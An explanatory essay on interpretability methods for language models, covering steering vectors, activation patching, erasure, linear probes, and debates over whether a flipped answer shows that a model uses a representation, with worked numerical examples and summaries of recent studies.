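# What Hidden-State Edits Show About How a Language Model Computes, and How Steering Differs from Correction

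## What is a hidden-state edit, and what does it mean for a model to use a representation?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word-piece. A hidden-state edit deliberately changes some of those numbers partway through a run, without changing the weights the model learned in training. Some researchers make such edits to control a model, for instance to make it more truthful or more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Others make them to learn how the model works. They change a piece of internal information and, if the answer changes, conclude that the model was using that information. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the edit did to the numbers and on what "using" means.

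### From hidden state to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feedforward block does further processing at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

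new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer writes into it, later layers read from it, and whatever a layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it. The hidden state is the content of the stream at one layer and one token position. An edit to the hidden state can therefore affect the answer in two ways. The added numbers can remain in the sum until the end, or later layers can read them and compute something different.

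In the final step, the model rescales the last hidden state (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). This gives every token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

For a question with two possible answers, the convenient quantity is the margin:

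margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the margin equals the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes that the margin therefore measures how far the final hidden state extends along one fixed direction, the "yes" column of the unembedding matrix minus the "no" column. A margin of −1 makes "no" about 2.7 times as probable as "yes". A flip is a change in the margin's sign. Counting only flips loses information, because it includes a move from −0.1 to +0.1 but misses a much larger move from −9 to −1.

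### Directions, probes and steering vectors

Much of this research assumes that a model encodes a property of the text, such as its sentiment or its truth, as a direction in the space of hidden states, and that states further along the direction represent the property more strongly. Researchers can look for such a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from hidden states. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights form a direction in the same space as the hidden states.

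Another method needs no training. It averages the hidden states from examples that have the property, does the same for examples that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this method to separate "derail" responses from the rest. It takes the difference of the two averages at layer 40, scales it to length one, and adds a multiple of it at every token position while the model writes. The multiple sets the strength and sign of the edit, and a run at strength zero is the baseline.

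A difference of means contains every average difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. The source of the hidden states also matters a good deal, and text that displays a behaviour can evidently be a poor source for a vector that produces it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed across three models and varied only the source. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average with vectors from the last token of a prompt, just before the model responds, and 19.8% of the time with vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the target behaviour.

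### Three edits on one hidden state

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, h = (2, 1). Suppose the average state is (6, 5) on questions whose right answer is yes and (3, 1) on questions whose right answer is no. The difference of means is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along v is the dot product h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

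For simplicity, suppose this is the last hidden state, there is no normalisation, and the "yes" column minus the "no" column is (−2, 3). The margin is then −2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = −1, so the model answers "no".

Steering adds the vector at a chosen strength a:

h + a·v

Patching replaces the hidden state with one recorded in another run, the donor run. It can replace the whole state, or only the component along v:

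h − (h·u)u + (d·u)u, where d is the donor's hidden state

Erasure removes the component along v and puts nothing in its place:

h − (h·u)u

The table applies each edit to h, with strength a = 1 and a donor state d = (4, 7).

| Edit | Resulting state | Component along v | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | no |
| Steering | (5, 5) | 7 | +5 | yes |
| Patching, whole state | (4, 7) | 8 | +13 | yes |
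| Patching, along v only | (5.6, 5.8) | 8 | +6.2 | yes |
| Erasure | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −3.4 | no |

The edits in three rows flip the answer. Patching the whole state copies everything in it from the donor run, so its margin is more than twice that of the patch along v, although both edits produce the same component along v. Steering adds 5 to that component whatever its starting value. Applied to the donor state, whose component is already 8, steering would give 13, far above the averages of 2.6 and 7.6 for the two groups of questions.

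Erasing the component sets it to zero, which here is below even the average value for "no" questions, so the edit pushes the answer further toward no. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn more generally, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, that setting activations to zero can take a model away from the states it normally occupies. Erasing one direction also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, because other directions may carry it too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe on the edited states before drawing any conclusion from an erasure.

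### Decodable, effective, used

Three claims about a piece of information in a hidden state are easy to confuse: that it is decodable, meaning a probe can recover it; that changing it can change the answer; and that the model uses it when processing ordinary text without edits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many findings are overstated because evidence for a weaker claim is described in the language of a stronger one, which they call confusing rungs on a causal ladder.

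Decodability is the easiest property to establish and shows the least about whether a model uses a representation. A hidden state has thousands of entries and carries a lot of information correlated with the input, which a probe will find whether or not any later layer uses it. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a robot-control model to predict how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95. They then shifted the hidden state at the first layer so that the probe would predict more progress. The predictions of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not move toward those of a later stage of the task. The contrast between the decoding and steering results is clear, though the steering test covered only five demonstrations.

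*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates what a probe can decode from what the model uses. It breaks a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B, a language model, into many smaller features and ranks them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model is to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

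Even a real effect can look different from one edit to the next. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicted common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions a linear probe recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model they tested. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. So the right answer was decodable and often went unsaid. Ding and Zhang then tried all three kinds of intervention on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

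- They erased the probe-related direction and measured how far apart the model's output probabilities stayed for 30 pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped. The difference shrank by 96.3%. Erasing a random direction left it almost unchanged.
- They changed only the component along that direction. Accuracy moved by 0.025 at most, which they could not distinguish from no effect.
- On 42 questions the model had got wrong, they replaced the whole hidden state at layer 27 with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense. The model now got 57.1% of them right.

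Erasing the direction has a large effect, but changing only its component has none, so whether the direction appears to matter depends on the edit. The erasure shows that the direction helps the model's output distinguish the paired prompts, but not that it controls the answer. Patching the whole state does change answers, but layer 27 is almost at the end of this model, and by then the donor's state may hold little besides the donor's finished answer.

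### What counts as use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" and found three levels of strictness. In the loosest usage, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it. A stricter usage requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to be in a format the system could use, for which linear decodability is a common test. The strictest requires the state to causally affect what the system does. They don't call any one level correct, because each suits different research.

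Showing that a hidden state affects a model's output is not enough to show that the model uses the information it carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. A person who navigates by the map uses its information about the city's streets. If a person could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would still have an effect, but not one that depended on that information. Similarly, a vector that flips a model's answer may do so because of the information it carries or in a way that doesn't depend on that information, and the flip looks the same in both cases.

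Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use a stricter standard. They say an edit changes the state a model computes from only when a later computation uses the new value according to its meaning. They test this on a task with known rules, where a model tracks a state through a series of moves. If the edit rewrites the state, the model should apply the next move to the rewritten state, and changing that move should change the result accordingly. The test is convincing where it can be run, but few natural tasks have a known rule for what must happen next, and Shih and colleagues could not repeat it in full on their translation and verb-tense tasks.

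A workable definition keeps their requirement about meaning but drops the requirement of a known rule. A model uses a representation when later computation responds to ordinary variation in some feature of the hidden state, with the effects that the feature's content predicts. "Ordinary variation" means the values the feature takes on normal text. This restriction matters in practice because, in two settings where steering worked well, Shih and colleagues found that the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change they were supposed to imitate. The reference to content excludes effects that the content doesn't predict, as in the spilled-milk example.

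Under this definition, a model can use a representation and reach a wrong answer because of it. As Yetman points out, someone who consistently holds a map upside down is still using it, and will get lost in a consistent way.

### A running example

Suppose a model is asked "Do penguins have knees?" and answers no, although penguins do have knees. The unedited row of the table, with a margin of −1, represents this run. When a researcher adds v, the margin rises to +5 and the model answers yes.

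One explanation is that v represents something like "the true answer is yes", that later layers normally use this feature, and that its value was too low for penguins. Another is that v raises the probability of the word "yes" after any question. We can't tell which explanation is right from how v was constructed, because every question in its source data with a true "yes" also had "yes" as its correct next word, so a difference of means would capture both. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found biases of this type in practice. How well a vector steered a model could depend on which answer token stood for the target behaviour.

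An obvious check is to add v to questions whose right answer is no. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar check when testing whether a model can report a concept inserted into its hidden states. Adding the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no did not increase yes answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the check on two other models, with 20 questions and 750 steered trials per question, and again found little general bias toward yes. But the rate of yes answers rose sharply on absurd questions closer in subject to the original one. For the penguin vector, then, "Do penguins have gills?" would be a better test than "Is Paris in Japan?", which would be too easy.

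The flipped answer doesn't show whether the edit acted on something the model uses, or whether it corrected the model or merely pushed it toward yes. In signal detection terms, a push toward yes would change the model's criterion but not its sensitivity. Answering one question does not settle the other, since v could act on a feature that later layers read and still set that feature to "yes" for the gills as well as the knees.

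## What does a flipped answer show, and what does it leave open?

In the running example, adding v to the hidden state changed the model's answer about penguins from no to yes. Written out in steps, the usual argument from a flip like this goes:

1. The two runs are the same except that the researcher added v in one of them.
2. The model answered no without v and yes with it.
3. So adding v changed the answer.
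4. v carries the information that the true answer is yes.
5. So the model uses that information when it answers such questions.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice and change only one thing. Step 4 rests on separate evidence, usually a probe or the way the researcher built the vector. Step 5 doesn't follow, because step 3 is about a vector and step 5 is about the information in it. The inference needs two more premises, and a flip alone supports neither: that v changed the answer because of the information it carries, and that the model computes the answer the same way when nobody edits anything. A map used to soak up spilled milk would also pass steps 1 to 4, even though the information on it has nothing to do with why it absorbs the milk.

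### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to models' refusals of harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain hidden states go with refusals? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
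| Intervention | Does changing the hidden state change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusals on the tested prompts | Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether the edit works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

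The top rung is easier to reach in a language model than in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. A researcher can rerun the penguin prompt with v added and see what the model would have answered under that edit. But this doesn't show what the model would have answered if its own earlier layers had set the "true answer is yes" feature higher and left everything else unchanged. To find that out, the researcher has to know which part of the hidden state is the feature, which is the point in dispute.

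Joshi and colleagues examined how often wording goes beyond the evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its language. Describing a patching result with the verb "encodes", for instance, could count as a mismatch. In roughly half the claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. This was a pilot study, and a mismatch is not necessarily an error, since many researchers use such verbs loosely.

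Their case study on steering concerns a vector that reliably makes a model more polite, or more likely to refuse. The experiment establishes that the probabilities of the outputs,

p(output | h replaced by h + a·v),

change with the strength a. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle. The claim that tends to follow, that the model "has a refusal variable", is about something else: an internal quantity that normally carries information from the prompt to the answer. A good handle need not be such a quantity. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or the edit may exploit a shortcut that the model's ordinary processing doesn't take. To support the stronger claim, they would want the vector to work on other kinds of text and to affect little besides the behaviour in question. Ideally, edits along it would also combine with the rest of the computation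 as the concept predicts.

### What else can flip an answer

If v did not flip the penguin answer through the information it carries, something else did. There are at least five candidates:

- A direct push on the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the final hidden state into the state at the edited layer, the added a·v, and the outputs of all later layers. If v points along the "yes" column of the unembedding matrix minus the "no" column, the a·v term can flip the answer without any later layer reading it. The worked example with two numbers was entirely of this kind, because the edit came after the last layer.
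- An unusual route. An edit can force a different answer by pushing the hidden state past a threshold that ordinary states don't reach, as in *Parasite Features* (2026), or by waking a pathway that is normally dormant.
- Entanglement with other information. The vector may carry the intended property along with something that merely accompanied it in the source data. In many of the datasets in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, almost half the inputs moved in the opposite direction to the intended one, and the suggested explanation is that the vectors had picked up such accompanying factors. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), on models that agree with users too readily, likewise treats an edit's power over a behaviour and its specificity to that behaviour as separate properties.
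- General disturbance. A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes.
- A near-tie. If the margin was close to zero to begin with, almost anything would tip it.

General disturbance can change a model's output consistently. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, along features that distinguish its default assistant from roleplay personas and story characters. They kept a feature only if, in at least two of six groups, at least 10 of 12 generations showed its effect. They then ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, at matching strengths, and 72% passed at the early layer, 60% at the middle layer and 40% at the late layer. Most of the random directions that passed had no clear character, and none reproduced the study's most specific effect, in which a persona began to speak or behave like the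 assistant. General disturbance is therefore a poor explanation for a change that specific.

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions also lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points, depending on the model and the task used to set the steering strength. A model impaired in this way will flip some answers on a yes/no test, including some from wrong to right.

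When two tokens are nearly tied, the model's choice can flip without any edit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports flips caused by the small rounding differences that arise when hardware groups prompts into different batches. The median gap between the competing tokens at these flips was 0.125. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) also links flips in models that read images to small differences between the top two probabilities. This qualifies even step 3 of the argument. If the unedited margin is tiny, a researcher should repeat the unedited run before attributing the flip to v.

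An edit can do several of these things at once, and each calls for a different control.

### Would erasing the vector settle it?

After adding v, a researcher can try the opposite edit, which erases the component along v. If adding v produces a behaviour, v is sufficient for it, at least on the tested prompts. If erasing the component removes the behaviour, that component is necessary for it. Neither result implies the other, so showing both makes a stronger case than showing only one.

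Suppose two features each push the model toward yes, and each is strong enough alone. Adding one of them is sufficient for a yes, but erasing it doesn't change the answer while the other is present. Information can also be necessary without being sufficient. A model can't answer the penguin question properly without the information that the question is about penguins, but adding "penguin" to the hidden state of some other question won't produce a yes. Ding and Zhang's direction for cause and effect looks like this second case, since erasing it had a large effect and changing its component had no effect they could measure.

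If erasing a representation doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may still use that representation. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues erased single features and rarely saw a change, even in behaviour they already knew was tied to the feature. They give two reasons. First, they found their features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active directions. Such networks often split one underlying feature into several, so erasing one piece leaves the others in place. Second, the model reads the same information at more than one token, so it can recover at one position what the researcher removed at another.

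Later layers can also make up for the loss of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it might have been expected to teach the network to cope with damage.

Much of this compensation may not be a response to damage at all, according to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (ablation is the general term for deleting a component). They gave four models statements to judge true or false, in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal on a scale λ. At +1 the core has its normal value, at 0 it has the midpoint between the true and the false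 statement, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. At each setting they measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the margin, and found a straight line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

A component with a negative γ opposes the core in both ordinary and edited runs, so they call it a counterweight. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

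A made-up example shows how this hides a representation from erasure. Suppose the core adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3. In an ordinary run, λ is 1 and the counterweight contributes −2, so the margin from the two is 3. Removing the core's signal reduces both the core's contribution and λ to 0, so the counterweight contributes +1. The margin falls from 3 to 1, a loss of only 2, although the core was contributing 5. With a stronger counterweight, there could be no loss at all.

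Another difficulty with erasure is that setting a component to zero, or to its average over a dataset, puts it at a different value of λ for each prompt. Two researchers who delete the same component by different methods may therefore make edits of quite different strengths. Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight-line response only for λ between −1 and +1, roughly the range of natural values. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off.

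### Different vectors, different places

Even if v passes both tests, it may not be the direction that matters, because other vectors can have the same effect. In the example with two numbers, h was (2, 1), the margin was −2 times the first number plus 3 times the second, and adding v = (3, 4) raised the margin from −1 to +5. Adding (−3, 0) instead gives the state (−1, 1), whose margin is also +5. But (−3, 0) points largely away from v (the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6), and adding it lowers the component along v from 2 to 0.2. If v stood for "the true answer is yes", this edit would flip the answer to yes while moving the hidden state toward "no" on that feature.

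Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove the general version for small edits. Near a given hidden state, the logits after steering are approximately

logits ≈ original logits + a·J·v,

where J is the matrix of slopes: how much each logit changes per unit change in each entry of the hidden state. If some vector w has no effect on the logits, so that J·w = 0, then v + w has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of w. Whenever such a w exists, infinitely many vectors are equivalent. One limit on the argument is that J depends on the prompt. A w that does nothing on the penguin question may do something on the next one, so testing a vector on varied prompts shrinks the set of equivalents.

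They also tested vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. When they added random vectors at right angles to v, classifier scores for the resulting text changed little. The average effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two means in standard deviations) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar scores, including for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54.

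The experiments are less convincing than the proof. Two steered models will get similar scores if their vectors have the same effect, but also if neither vector does much. The logits also differed: for truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved them by a distance of 113, and adding the right-angled vector moved them by another 118. In a further test, the effect size for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. Their experiments do show that text classifiers often can't distinguish these vectors, which is a problem for anyone whose only evidence is a classifier's score.

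Not every vector works equally well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. Two new vectors, constrained during training to be at right angles to the original, did not perform as well. Different vectors can also share a mechanism. In the refusal experiments of *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), several steering methods worked through the same circuit of later components. So the existence of an equivalent vector undermines the claim that v is the only refusal direction, but it doesn't show that the model has several ways to refuse.

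The same problem arises with locations in the network, where researchers first encountered it. In causal tracing, a researcher scrambles the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then patches in hidden states from a run on the intact sentence to see which ones restore the answer "Seattle". This seemed to show where a model stores a fact. The editing method ROME then rewrote facts by changing the weights at a layer that tracing had pointed to, and its success seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

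*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work better at layers where that fact's tracing effect is large. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer ROME uses by default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. However, an edit that succeeds at nearly any layer can't confirm that the fact was in one place. ROME changes weights, not hidden states, but the reasoning from a successful edit is the same.

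### Would a probe settle it?

Step 4 of the argument, that v carries the relevant information, often has the best support. Even together, a good probe and a successful flip along the same direction may not be enough to establish the full argument. Experiments have found directions that work well as probes but don't flip the answer when edited, and directions that flip the answer but work poorly as probes.

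In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym. Each vector was the model's mean hidden state on prompts with worked examples minus its mean on bare prompts. Adding the vector to the hidden state on a bare prompt can make the model do the task. Nadaf also tested, in six models, whether the right answer could be read from any layer when the model ran without steering. The test used the "logit lens", which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to intermediate hidden states. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering worked but the lens rarely found the right answer. The most extreme case was country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy but the right answer was among the lens's top ten candidates only 5.6% of the time. A more powerful probe, a small neural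 network, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases.

The other 5 are weaker evidence than they look. Three come from the task of naming an object's colour, where a probe trained on shuffled answers scored nearly perfectly by predicting common colours, so no real signal could have stood out. All the decoders were used to detect the answer ("Paris"), not the task ("name the capital"). Nadaf interprets the vectors as carrying an instruction that later layers execute. If so, the model uses information that the decoders weren't meant to detect.

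*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which a direction separates two kinds of prompt but steering along it doesn't control the answer. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, and Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents that distinction and acts on it. They computed a difference of means at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it also separated paper from settled outcomes on new prompts. They then steered along it on 648 prompts that asked the model to choose a wager and a level of risk. The median change in both was zero at every strength. The average wager rose slightly whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "paper", whereas a direction that controlled the wager would have raised it one way and lowered it the other.

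The researchers report a weakness in their null result. When they asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. If the edit barely changes answers about the property it is meant to change, its failure to change wagers doesn't show much about whether wagers depend on that property. Better evidence comes from matched pairs without steering, where the size of the difference along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the difference in wagers (0.07) or in risk (0.001).

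Adding a direction that detects a concept well can even make the model express that concept less. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found this in 15 pairings of model and concept.

These cases are exceptions, since reading and steering usually succeed together. In Nadaf's data, both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations, by a lenient standard of 10% accuracy. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the main predictor of where steering works is how easily a linear readout recovers the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better where the two groups of hidden states are further apart, but cautions that this is a correlation and may not reflect anything the model uses. A good probe helps in choosing where to try an edit, and a successful edit makes it more likely that the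 probe found something relevant, but neither shows that the edit worked by changing what the probe read.

### The case for interventions

A flipped answer can still show something that probing can't. A probe can be accurate even if the direction it reads has no influence on the output, because some earlier feature may produce both the readable signal and the answer. In steering, the researcher sets the value along that direction, so whatever normally accompanies that value in the prompt can't be responsible for the change. A repeatable flip that random vectors of the same size don't produce therefore rules out pure correlation between the edited state and the answer.

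Control is also useful without an explanation. If a vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests, its users may not care whether it is the variable the model itself uses to refuse or one of many vectors that would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, and describe the limitation they found as "representational, not functional". Some pragmatic interpretability researchers go further and propose judging methods by how well they do on well-chosen test tasks, whether or not they explain the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They give the example of probes built on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed.

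Researchers can test for some of these failures without knowing the mechanism. Nadaf took vectors from one wording of a task and applied them to seven others. For antonyms in the base Llama model, accuracy was 74% on both the original and the new wordings, and for translation into Spanish it fell from 83% to 66%. A user can judge from these figures how far to trust each vector on a reworded prompt, but not how it would behave in a long conversation or on a prompt written to defeat it. To predict what a vector would do in cases nobody has tried, the user would need to know why it works.

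## Can an edit work through a route the model does not normally take?

An edit can work through a route the model does not normally take, even in a network with only three hidden numbers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe patches that change a model's answer as if they had changed a feature the model relies on, but that work through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. They call mistaking such a patch for a change to that feature an interpretability illusion.

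Patching along a direction changes an answer only if the donor state differs from the original state along that direction and later computation responds to the change. The first condition is needed because the patch moves the state by exactly that difference. A direction can meet both conditions without being where the model keeps the feature, because it may be a sum of two parts that meet one condition each. Makelov and colleagues call a part disconnected if it has no effect on the output, even if it varies with the feature. They call a part dormant if it could affect the output but has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs.

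### A worked example

Their network takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs the third number plus twice the second. The output is therefore always x. The first number is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the original run has x = −1 and the donor run has x = 1. Take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is made of equal parts of the disconnected number and the dormant one. The donor's component along v is 1/√2 and the original's is −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2·v:

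(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

The output is now −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the same as in the donor run.

| Patched from the donor run | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second number | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third number | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along v | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Patching the first or second number alone doesn't change the output. Patching along v does, because v combines the two numbers, so a difference in the first produces a change in the second. The third number, which carries x in every ordinary run, is still −1. A researcher who saw only the outputs could not tell the patch along v from the patch of the third number.

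Steering can produce the same output without the disconnected part. Adding (0, 1, 0) to the original state also gives an output of 1, because the researcher chooses the size of the added vector instead of taking it from the difference between two runs.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with a clause like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The feedforward block of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task, so a direction there that seems to carry the signal would be suspicious.

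The block computes 3,072 numbers internally and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 that it adds to the hidden state. At least 2,304 of the internal dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it gives the answer expected if the feature had changed. They trained one direction inside the feedforward block and one in the hidden state after layer 8, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. The table shows the percentage of the margin between the two names that each patch removed. At 100% the average margin is zero, and a negative figure means that the patch widened the margin in favor of the right name.

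| Patch | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward block | −8% | 0% |
| Hidden state, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Inside the feedforward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that no later component can read. In the hidden state, the direction lost little of its effect after removal of the part that three of the main attention heads reading the signal do not use. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues accept the hidden-state direction as genuine, so they object to where and how researchers use DAS, and they recommend using it on the hidden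 state.

Perhaps their most persuasive experiment used a feedforward block with random weights. They trained a direction inside the random block and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The effect on the margin was larger than before. A random block can't have learned anything about names, so a direction like this can exist wherever a block receives the signal and can write to the hidden state.

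They found the same pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they trained directions to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole block did almost nothing. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could rewrite facts at layers where tracing had not located them. At layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction inside the feedforward block, and it too depends on a disconnected part. Activating a dormant route is acceptable in editing because the aim is to change the model.

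### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they dispute both Makelov et al.'s experiments and their definition of an illusion.

On the name task, they treat a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher rates (about 85% in one case). They also distrust the margin as a measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the margin without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components carry this signal, so patching one of them will rarely flip an answer, although three shifts that each removed half the margin would. The margin seems the better measure for detecting a dormant route, but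 the low flip rate means a careful user of DAS would probably have rejected this direction anyway.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could make a model return one fixed answer, and that such a direction would probably fail on any other fact.

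They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries x. A change along (0, −1, 2) also has no effect on the output, so removing every disconnected part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, which makes the good direction look illusory. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40%, so the bad direction scores higher than the good one.

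This result depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Rescaling it to length one, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, gives it its full effect in both cases, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. Rescaling removes Wu and colleagues' objection in this example, although they write that rescaling would strengthen it. The test can't identify the bad direction in the small network with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes to 768 dimensions.

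The main disagreement is about which coordinates are real. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that the small network's axes can be rotated so that one of them is (1, 1, 0)/√2. On ordinary inputs, the component along this axis is x/√2, and the output changes by √2 for each unit of it, so the axis accounts for the whole output. Of the other two axes, one is now disconnected and the other dormant, and nothing in the algebra favours the original axes over the rotated ones.

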